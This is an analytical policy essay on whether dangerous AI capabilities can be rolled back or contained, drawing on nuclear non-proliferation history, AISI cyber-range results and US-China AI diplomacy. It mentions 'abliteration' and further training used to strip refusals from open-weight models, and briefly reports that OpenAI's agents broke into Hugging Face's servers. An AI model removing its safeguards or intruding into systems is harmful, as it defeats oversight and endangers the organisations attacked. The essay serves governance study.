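# When the Spread of Dangerous AI Capabilities Can Be Reversed or Contained

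## What has to be taken back, and from whom

Since 1945 governments have tried to stop dangerous weapons from spreading and, less often, to get states to give up weapons they already had. They now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI) models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model has a *dangerous capability* if it can give substantial help with mass harm, chiefly through serious cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

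The vocabulary comes mostly from weapons policy. *Proliferation* is the spread of a weapon or capability to new holders. The United States had the only atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) notes that some American policymakers had expected the monopoly to last indefinitely. *Rollback* means that a holder gives up a capability it has or is building, or loses it through someone else's action. The usual example is South Africa, which dismantled its own nuclear arsenal. *Containment* keeps a capability from spreading to new holders while the present ones keep it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting states founded in 1974, serves this purpose by restricting trade in bomb materials. *Harm limitation* reduces the damage a capability can do after it has spread. Britain gave civilians gas masks in 1938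 because it could not remove the poison gas that other states held.

Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer states than many people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Dozens could have built or acquired them by now, but Vermeer counts only ten that ever did. Suppliers' controls cannot explain all of that gap, since a state with the means to build a bomb may not want one.

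### What a rollback may have to remove

A state that loses a weapon may still be able to make another, so a rollback may have to deal with up to four things: the weapon itself, the inputs for making a replacement, the know-how, and the motive. Know-how stays in people's heads and files after the weapon is destroyed. A state that keeps the know-how and some of the inputs has *latency*, the ability to build or rebuild a weapon quickly after giving it up. Outsiders can influence a holder's motive if they have *leverage*, meaning something they can grant, withhold or inflict to change its decision.

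How hard each of these is to remove depends a great deal on the technology.

| | Nuclear warhead | Pathogen | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A physical device that inspectors can count and dismantle | A sample that fits in a freezer and can grow into more | A computer file; a copy costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place |
| Inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium, from large industrial plants | Cells, reagents and equipment that ordinary laboratories also buy; for some viruses, synthetic DNA | For training, thousands of advanced chips, plus data and electricity; for running, far fewer chips |
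| Know-how | Weapon design and manufacture, known to few specialists | Published methods, plus manual skill that takes practice | Training methods, some public and some secret; running a finished model takes much less skill |
| Motive | Usually a state's security or prestige | A wish for a weapon, though many holders do medical research | Mostly revenue and research; few holders want the dangerous part |

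Nuclear know-how spreads very differently from the bomb itself, and the history of the first bomb is a warning about how know-how leaks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. He infers that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even under that level of security. A stolen file of model weights is already the finished object, whereas a government whose spy stole a bomb design still had to produce the plutonium.

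This is why so many proposals for AI target the inputs. Vermeer argues that non-physical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones, and that effective regimes have mostly focused on physical ones. Several of the proposals in Hatz's review treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium. The comparison works reasonably well for a model that nobody has trained yet, but much less well for one that already exists, because running a model takes only a fraction of the hardware needed to train it.

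The analogy is weakest on motive. A warhead has almost no use except as a weapon, so a government that no longer wants the weapon can give it up. An AI model is a general-purpose product. A company that sells one for writing software may have no interest in cyberattacks, but the same ability to find flaws can be used to repair them or to exploit them. Persuading such a company means asking it to give up, or at least restrict, something it wants for good reasons.

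### Weights, training and the two kinds of holder

An AI language model is a long list of numbers called *weights*. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the usual figure of billions. At the start of *training*, the weights are roughly random. The developer gives the model text with the next fragment hidden. A program measures how far the model's guess is from the real fragment, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After a great many of these steps, the weights hold whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or computer networks. No single weight contains a dangerous capability, so nobody can find it and delete it as they could a recipe in a book.

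*Running* the model is separate from training it and takes much less computation. A computer loads the weights, converts the user's request into numbers, combines those numbers with the weights and produces an answer one fragment (a "token") at a time. This does not change the weights or wear them out.

*Further training* starts from finished weights and continues adjusting them on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model polite and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the weights can use it to teach the model to comply with those requests, for a small fraction of the original training cost.

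Who has the weights therefore decides who controls the model. With a *hosted model*, such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can screen requests, close accounts or switch the model off. With an *open-weight model* the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless", because users can bypass them. One method, "abliteration", strips out a model's tendency to refuse. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". (That is a count of search results and includes many variants of the same models, so it says more about how common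 the practice is than about how dangerous the results are.)

In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, for example, the company's staff turned to open-weight models for part of the investigation because the safeguards on leading hosted models wrongly flagged their reverse engineering as an attack. But in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious actors. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, and they doubt that better defences can make up the difference, since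 biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. The companies' argument is most persuasive on computer security, where defenders can patch a flaw once they have found it, while Barnett and Scher's is most persuasive on biology.

Who has to give up a capability depends on what has to be taken back. In the nuclear cases, the holder was a government with a few sites. For a hosted model, it is a company and perhaps the firm that owns the data centre. For an open-weight model, it is everyone who has made a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

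### Four routes by which a capability spreads

Publication is the simplest route. A developer posts the weights, and from then on the capability is available to anyone with suitable hardware.

A thief can get the same file through an intrusion, a bribed employee or a careless contractor. Theft may spread a capability less widely than publication does, since a government that steals weights has reasons to keep them to itself. It can also go unnoticed, because the victim still has its copy. Barnett and Scher rightly list protecting "algorithmic secrets" separately from protecting weights, because stolen training methods help a rival build the next model as well as this one.

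*Distillation* copies part of a model's ability without taking its weights. Someone sends a hosted model a great many requests and trains another model on the answers. Each request can look like ordinary use, which makes distillation harder to police than a break-in.

The last route is independent rebuilding, in which a second developer uses its own chips, data and staff to train a model of similar capability. Published research may help, as may knowing that such a model is possible. The second developer takes nothing from the first, and nothing the first does to its own model will prevent the rebuilding. It can still happen if the first developer declines to publish, guards its servers and watches for suspicious customers. The remaining options are to control the inputs or influence the second developer's motive.

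### What the models can do

Whether reversing or containing the spread is worth a government's effort depends on how dangerous the capabilities are. The evidence of danger is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biology.

The best public tests of AI cyberattack capabilities come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI builds "ranges", simulated networks in which a model attempts a complete attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network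 had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network.

A month later, a newer version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the first range in 3 of 10 attempts, so the capability was no longer limited to one company. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both models beat that trend, though the estimate is shaky for the longest tasks because it relies on only six tasks of eight hours or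 more.

AISI responded to the obvious objection that these networks were too easy by building "Zero Energy", a harder range that took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Its designers deliberately planted no route in. They gave it separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The model had to obtain the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research section. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded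 in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

That result has limits. A configuration error let the models reach internal services without breaking in from outside, so the test measured what they could do once they had partial access. No human security team was watching. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their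 own.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the test isn't representative of what a customer could do with a hosted model. It would be roughly the normal condition for an open-weight model, because users can easily remove refusals. Open-weight models recently trailed hosted ones by 4 to 7 months on AISI's cyber tests, and Haigh expects open models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

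Biology has no equivalent demonstration. Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and CBS News reports that the company banned the accounts, but the disclosure does not establish how much Claude helped them. The best test of how much models help is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77). They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught them the techniques. The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing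 a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but that difference falls just short of significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

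So the trial gives some evidence against a very large benefit to novices, but it was too small, given the success rates observed, to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Part of the difficulty was the manual skill in the table's know-how row; both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also frequently produced wrong DNA sequences, a weakness that later models may not share. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with the models' safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Participants got access to the newest general model in the trial, GPT-5, about two weeks before the end.

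## Political goals: why governments give programmes up

Most states that looked into building nuclear weapons dropped the idea, usually long before they had a weapon. *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation* (Müller and Schmidt 2010) counts 36 states that have had nuclear weapons activities of some kind since 1945. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so as many as 27 have stopped, or somewhat fewer if any of the others were still at work.

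Forecasters expected more countries to build the bomb because they looked at what states were able to do. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it had the physical ability. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist who quotes Healey in the magazine Asterisk, concludes that most countries weighed the benefits against the drawbacks and decided against the bomb. He thinks a country willing to accept those drawbacks would have succeeded, given time and luck. Pakistan succeeded after its leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had talked of having to "eat grass or leaves" to get the bomb.

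The harder thing to explain is why a government that has already started changes its mind.

### South Africa

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It secretly acquired them in late 1979. *Apartheid and Aggression*, a chapter on South Africa, Angola and the bomb, describes a white-minority government that faced unrest at home, neighbours eager to see it fall, and an increasingly bloody war against Angolan and Cuban forces armed with Soviet weapons. No ally had promised to defend it. It went on to build six devices but did not publicly test or announce them.

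By the end of the 1980s the threat and the government were both changing. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement that sent the Cuban troops home. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon began to dismantle apartheid. He also closed the weapons programme. The Atomic Energy Corporation, the state arms company and parts of the military and intelligence services fought the closure in private, according to *A theory of nuclear disarmament*, an article that compares the known cases of states giving up nuclear arms. The foreign ministry wanted South Africa to become "a respected member of the international community" by disarming and joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement in which most of the world's states promise not to acquire the bomb.

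Technicians dismantled the nuclear devices, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk waited until March 1993 to tell parliament that the weapons had existed, so international inspectors had to confirm that an arsenal they had never seen was gone.

Scholars still disagree about how much the fading of the Soviet threat contributed to South Africa's decision to disarm. The question is hard to settle because the war in Angola, the Cold War and apartheid all wound down within a few years of one another. It seems unlikely that a South African government would have given up its weapons at the height of the war. But a government that merely felt safer could easily have locked its six devices in a vault. De Klerk's government destroyed them and opened its nuclear plants to inspectors, which makes more sense if it also wanted to end the country's international isolation.

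### Argentina, Brazil and Sweden

Argentina and Brazil worried mainly about each other. Neither joined the NPT in 1968, and under military governments both developed uranium enrichment, which can make fuel for reactors or for bombs, but neither built a bomb. The rivalry began to ease in 1979, when they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river. Civilian presidents took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and later in the decade they toured each other's enrichment plants. In 1991 the two countries agreed to ban nuclear explosives and created a joint agency to inspect both. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, well after they had changed course.

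Sweden seemed much more likely to build the bomb. In 1957 American intelligence analysts judged it likely to produce its first weapons in about 1961. It had the industry, belonged to no alliance and lay across the Baltic from the Soviet Union. But the plan divided the country. Opponents organised on a large scale, supporters organised against them, and the keenest advocates of a Swedish bomb eventually became isolated. This happened while the Soviet Union was building up its nuclear forces and many people doubted that the United States would risk a nuclear war for Western Europe. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

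### Security, economics or norms

The simplest explanation for reversals is security. If states build nuclear weapons because they feel threatened, they should stop when the threat recedes or when an ally offers protection. This fits South Africa reasonably well, but not Sweden, which faced a growing threat nearby. It fits Argentina and Brazil in part, but saying that they disarmed because tensions fell is somewhat circular, since one of the main signs of falling tension was that they were opening their nuclear plants to each other. The explanation also fits poorly with what happened after the Soviet Union collapsed. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, while Russia, which had less to fear than any of them, kept its own.

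Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* credits "nuclear reversal" mostly to the United States, which created a political climate that encouraged states to give up weapons programmes or hold them back. It also argues that many of these states never fully renounced nuclear weapons and were *hedging*, which means keeping the ability to build a weapon later without building one now. If Levite is right, some apparent rollbacks are pauses, and governments may resume their programmes when the political climate changes.

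Events in 2026 give this some support. AMC Insights (2026), a commentary from Uppsala University, notes that Finland plans to drop its ban on hosting nuclear weapons and that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, has indicated that his country might consider pursuing its own. It links both to weakening security guarantees. Such talk is what one would expect from states whose restraint depended on an ally's protection, though it is still far from a weapons programme.

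The political scientist Etel Solingen looks instead at how a country's rulers expect to prosper. A nuclear programme can deprive a country of trade, foreign investment and international loans, so leaders who want these have more to lose from one than leaders who rely on protected industries and a closed economy. If she is right, a programme should end when an outward-looking coalition takes power, even if the country is no safer. Potter (2010) reviews the field in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* and finds Solingen's evidence the most persuasive of the work on domestic politics, though it comes mainly from nine states in East Asia and the Middle East. Solingen is sceptical of the security explanation. Superpower commitments did not lead North Korea, Iraq, Israel or Pakistan to renounce the bomb, and she finds that the lack of a guarantee played no part when Argentina, Brazil and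 South Africa reversed course.

South Africa, which badly needed to rejoin the world economy, fits Solingen's theory. Argentina and Brazil fit it less neatly than they first appear to, since their presidents were touring each other's nuclear plants before either country had opened its economy very far. Sweden is harder for the theory to explain, because it traded heavily with the rest of the world both when it was pursuing the bomb and when it stopped, so trade cannot explain why it stopped. Potter's own research adds Belarus, where economics seems to have had little to do with the decision. Its head of state, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who considered the weapons immoral and unnecessary.

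Müller and Schmidt put more weight on norms, the shared standards of how a respectable state behaves. They found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities fell after 1960. They attribute this partly to a 1961 United Nations General Assembly resolution, proposed by Ireland and adopted unanimously, that called for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments of states that became independent after the resolution learned from the start that a good member of the international community did not have nuclear weapons. The norm affected older states less, because their governments had learned that they were entitled to whatever arms were standard at the time, but these states also began to end their programmes in this period.

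This measure is flawed because decolonisation added dozens of states after 1960, most of them without a nuclear industry, so the proportion with weapons activities would have fallen even if no government had changed its mind. Sweden fits the norms account well, and South Africa fits it to a degree. Argentina and Brazil, which stayed out of the treaty until after they had ended their weapons activities, fit it badly.

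Statistical studies are inconclusive. A study by Philipp Bleek, cited by Potter, finds that joining the NPT does not affect whether a state starts a programme, but that members who do start one are less likely to finish. Mattiacci and Jones find that the non-proliferation regime makes states that already have programmes *less* likely to abandon them. They also find that latency makes a state more likely to reverse as well as to build. Bleek's result is compatible with their finding on the regime, because a programme can continue for years without producing a bomb or being abandoned. Perhaps the regime deters less committed governments, so those that go ahead are unusually determined.

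The treaty is now under strain. According to *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, the review conference in April and May 2026 ended without agreement, the first time three in a row had done so. SWP rejects the view that this is catastrophic.

None of the three explanations covers all four countries. In South Africa, Argentina and Brazil, new leaders with different aims took office before the programme ended, and in Sweden the supporters of the bomb lost a political fight. So the evidence that rollback usually follows a change in what a government wants is much stronger than the evidence for any account of how to bring that change about.

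### How badly did they want it?

A government that stops without much of a struggle may never have wanted the weapon very much, so its restraint may be a poor guide to what a more determined government would do. Similarly, the political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks the NPT as a whole looks successful mainly because few leaders have ever wanted what it forbids. The 27 or so states that stopped therefore cannot be read as a success rate of three in four.

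*A theory of nuclear disarmament* tries to deal with this by defining a hard case as one in which a state completely dismantles its arsenal despite having a working weapons industry whose members want to keep it going and a public culture that treats the weapons as vital. No historical case meets all these conditions. South Africa had the arsenal and most of the industry, but its bomb was secret, so de Klerk had no national myth to argue against. States that stopped before they had a weapon are easier cases still, partly because people tend to mind losing something more than never getting it.

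Missing evidence makes the problem worse. Levite warns that poor data may have distorted the findings of many earlier studies, a serious worry when the programmes were secret.

The governments that lead in AI would be hard cases by this standard, because they have a large industry with a great deal of money at stake and have told their citizens for years that leadership in AI is vital. The closest match in the article is Britain's ban on its slave trade in 1807, when the trade was profitable, powerful interests defended it and the country was at war with Napoleon. Campaigners won by changing what the public would tolerate, and they turned the rivalry with France to their advantage. So a government can give up something valuable during a contest with another power. But the campaigners could point to suffering that had gone on for generations, whereas the worst harms from AI models are still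 mostly forecasts.

### What major powers have been willing to restrict

Nuclear rollback has mostly involved smaller states, but the United States and China matter most for AI, so the record of restraint among major powers is more relevant. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) draw two broad conditions from the history of arms control.

Governments have to find restraint desirable before they will give up a weapon. They weigh its military value against how horrible they think it is, including how much it threatens civilians or the stability of the political order. Most governments have renounced chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the greater military value of nuclear weapons and conclude that arms control succeeds most often with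 weapons that are not especially valuable.

Restraint also has to be feasible, and this depends on several practical matters:

- **Clarity.** Complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.
- **Ability to comply.** Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. That restraint collapsed after German aircraft bombed central London by mistake in August 1940.
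- **Ability to verify.** Each side needs some way of knowing that the other is keeping its word.
- **Number of countries.** The fewer that have to agree, the better. In much of Cold War arms control, two were enough.

Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. Governments keep to limits mostly because they fear that a rival will respond to any violation with one of its own.

AI does badly on much of this list because it is a general-purpose technology with great commercial value, the term has no sharp definition, and software is hard to inspect. Lamberth and Scharre think a regime to stop AI from spreading would probably fail, but that states might agree to limit particular military uses. They were writing in 2023 about armed forces. A rule against publishing models above some level of danger would be different, because there would be fewer developers to monitor but each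 would have far more money at stake.

Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) are more pessimistic. For *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, they searched the arms control treaties signed since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

Three major arms control treaties restricted weapons that seemed to have little military value at the time. The major powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention when they already had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought that germ weapons would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect". The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned the deployment of nuclear weapons in orbit, where few people at the time thought they would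 be much use, but left states free to develop them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew from it once such defences began to look viable.

Lamberth and Scharre's history suggests other cases in which states may have accepted limits on weapons because they could still meet their goals. States banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them, and armies have plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying neutron bombs, and both had other nuclear weapons. Their treaties on long-range missiles capped or cut the numbers and left each side able to destroy the other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty went further and eliminated a whole class of missiles, but bombers and other missiles could reach many of the same targets.

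Restraint on anti-satellite weapons is probably the best counterexample. Both superpowers limited their deployment during the Cold War without any formal agreement, even though the ability to destroy satellites is valuable and jamming only partly replaces it. But they limited only deployment, and both had already developed the weapons.

The claim about substitutes therefore still holds, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because once a government has given up a weapon, it is easy to say that the weapon had little value or that something else could do the job. President Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons programme is an example. Emery-Xu and colleagues would point to the nuclear arsenal as the substitute, while *A theory of nuclear disarmament* points to a growing norm against using disease as a weapon and to the outcry over American herbicides in Vietnam. Both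 explanations may well be partly right, and there are too few cases to tell how much each mattered.

It is also a claim about major powers limiting themselves, and they have a much better record of keeping dangerous technology away from others. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the NPT while adding thousands of warheads to their own arsenals. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this kind of arrangement, in which a small club holds the technology and follows some rules about its use, the only multilateral option with a strong precedent. It protects the members' lead, it needs less intrusive inspection, and a violation matters less, since the tenth nuclear power changes the balance far less than the first did. But they add that it can't work if the technology spreads too easily to keep inside the club, and published model weights spread more easily than almost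 anything else.

### What Washington and Beijing want from AI

Both governments want AI for growth and for strength against the other, and both have said that they want some protection from its misuse.

After President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in 2026, their teams signalled interest in working together on AI "guardrails" and agreed to set up further talks. Writing in The Wire China that June, the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper relayed unconfirmed American reports that the planned topics included misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, autonomous weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI systems. In September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express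 Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). An incident channel requires little of either government, because neither has to give up a model or a plan to report an accident.

Their domestic policies show the same mixture. The American government's AI Action Plan strongly endorses open models as a source of innovation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing of high-risk models before release and told agencies to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. China treats open-weight AI as central to its industrial strategy. In 2025 its internet regulator urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-affiliated think tank tested 15 Chinese coding models for misuse and other risks. Neither country has set out to abandon AI capabilities, and both are trying to keep the benefits while limiting accidents.

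Loke and Casper think open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation. Researchers in either country can download and test the other's models, so neither government has to trust the other's claims or let inspectors into its laboratories. A disaster caused by an open model would also probably turn the public in both countries against open models in general, which would hurt both governments because they want to keep publishing them.

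But they acknowledge that the two countries' interests also clash. Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they weaken the effect of American controls on chip exports. American officials worry that they will lose control over the technology open models run on, and that Chinese leadership will undermine the export controls. Chinese companies make 41% of the models people download from Hugging Face. An American proposal to restrict dangerous open models would therefore look to Chinese policymakers much like a proposal to restrict Chinese ones, whatever its intent.

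Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues that rivalry of this kind doesn't have to rule out restraint. He is concerned with a larger danger, that people lose control of superintelligent AI. In his simple model, which uses invented numbers, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds such a system first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you may well prefer to wait. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*. Each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Carlsmith accepts that the model fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will rush regardless.

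Misuse by criminals and terrorists fits this model less well. The damage is smaller than extinction, and publishing a strong AI model immediately brings users, influence and a central place in other people's products. If the United States kept a dangerous model private and a Chinese company published an equivalent one, American restraint would have delayed misuse only a little, and the same is true in reverse. Each government therefore has more reason to want the other to hold back than to hold back itself.

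The balance between shared and competing interests is most favourable in biology. An engineered virus would spread across borders, neither government gains if a terrorist group can make one, and a developer that withholds detailed help with dangerous pathogens loses few customers. The two governments also share an interest in cybersecurity, since criminals attack companies in both countries, but they have more reasons to resist limits there. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that cyber weapons derive nearly all their value from secrecy, so a government that listed its own for an inspector would ruin them. The commercial difficulty may be even greater, because a rule limiting the ability to find software flaws would cover much of what both countries are competing to sell.

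## Leverage: what can make a holder give way

Outsiders can rarely replace a government that wants a weapon with one that doesn't, but they can make the weapon less attractive by offering rewards for giving it up and threatening penalties for keeping it.

### The bargain as an inequality

Suppose a weapons programme is worth *V* to the government that has it. Outsiders offer a reward *R* for giving it up and threaten a cost *C* for refusing. The government doubts both. It puts the chance that the outsiders will honour the reward at *q*, and the chance that they will impose the cost at *p*. If it gives up the programme, it can expect *qR*. If it refuses, it keeps *V* but can expect to lose *pC*. So it gives up when

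*V* < *qR* + *pC*

In arbitrary units, let *V* be 10, *R* be 8, *C* be 10 and *p* be 0.5. If the government thinks there is an even chance of getting the reward (*q* = 0.5), the right-hand side is 4 + 5 = 9, and it keeps the programme. If *q* rises to 0.8, the right-hand side is 6.4 + 5 = 11.4, and it gives the programme up. The outsiders changed the decision only by becoming easier to believe, without raising the reward or strengthening the threat.

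With these numbers, the deal works only if *q* is above 0.625. A larger reward can make up for some distrust, but the reward needed rises quickly as *q* falls. At a *q* of 0.1, the outsiders would have to offer more than 50, five times what the programme is worth.

The model leaves out a good deal. It treats a government as one person with a fixed *V*, but the scientists and officers who run a programme may want to keep it after the president has lost interest. Threats can also raise *V*, since a government that expects an attack has more use for a bomb. The model also leaves out timing. Dismantling a plant takes months and the rewards may take years to arrive, so the holder usually has to give up the capability before it is rewarded. A government that keeps its know-how gives up less than the full *V*, and can restart the programme if the other side cheats. Finally, outsiders have to guess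 *V*, which the holder has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

### Allies that could not afford to refuse

The threat worked best against two governments that relied on the United States for their survival. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began seeking a bomb in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew a division of about 20,000 American troops. Park arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials warned him that the purchase would endanger loans for South Korea's nuclear power stations and, more seriously, the alliance. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

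South Korea would probably have been less safe with a bomb but no American alliance than it was before, so *C* was enormous. American protection also reduced *V*, because a protected country has less need of its own bomb. Asterisk describes such arrangements as transactional, with allies of either superpower getting protection in return for giving up their nuclear ambitions.

Taiwan took longer to give way. It started a weapons effort after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and bought a research reactor from Canada. In 1976, under American pressure, it promised not to pursue reprocessing, but it later resumed the work in secret. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, was among those who told Washington. He left for the United States in January 1988. The Americans then insisted that Taiwan shut the reactor, and it did.

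Taiwan depended on the United States throughout, so it always stood to lose a lot by defying Washington. It gambled that *p*, the chance that Washington would find out and act, was low.

That chance also depends on what else the threatening government wants. In the 1980s, US law required the government to cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear work. The government waived the requirement because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and Pakistan developed nuclear weapons.

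### Libya, Ukraine and the price of a broken promise

Libya was nobody's ally, and the pressure on it came from sanctions. The United Nations had imposed sanctions in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, and separate American sanctions kept American oil companies out. In March 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, opened secret talks with Britain and the United States about his weapons programmes. That October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for Libyan centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In December Gaddafi announced he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States took away the nuclear equipment, lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

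Libya's talks began in the month the United States invaded Iraq, so some people credit Gaddafi's fear of being invaded next. In *Who "Won" Libya?*, Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock give more weight to the deal itself. Washington asked Gaddafi to change his policies without demanding that he leave power, and each side could see the other taking steps in return. Libya was also an easier case than it looks. *V* was low because much of its centrifuge equipment was still in crates.

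In March 2011 NATO countries began bombing Libya to protect civilians during an uprising, and in October rebels killed Gaddafi. Western governments had never promised to protect him from his own people, so in a narrow sense they had kept the bargain. But his fate exposes a gap in the inequality, which assumes that a government escapes the cost by complying. Let *r* be the chance that it suffers the cost anyway. The condition then becomes

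*V* < *qR* + (*p* − *r*)*C*

A threat is useful only if the people making it can also promise to hold back. In the example that succeeded, with *q* at 0.8, an *r* of only 0.2 reduces the total from 11.4 to 9.4, and the government keeps its programme.

Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory partly in return for security promises. It had about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow kept the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. None of them promised to fight for it. Ukraine also got fuel for its power reactors and American money for dismantling missiles, and the last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and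 launched a full invasion in 2022.

Ukraine may well have been unable to keep the weapons. It would have needed to gain control of them, maintain them and endure isolation while its economy was collapsing. But a leader considering a similar offer today will care less about Ukraine's options in 1994 than about the fact that Russia later broke the assurances it had signed.

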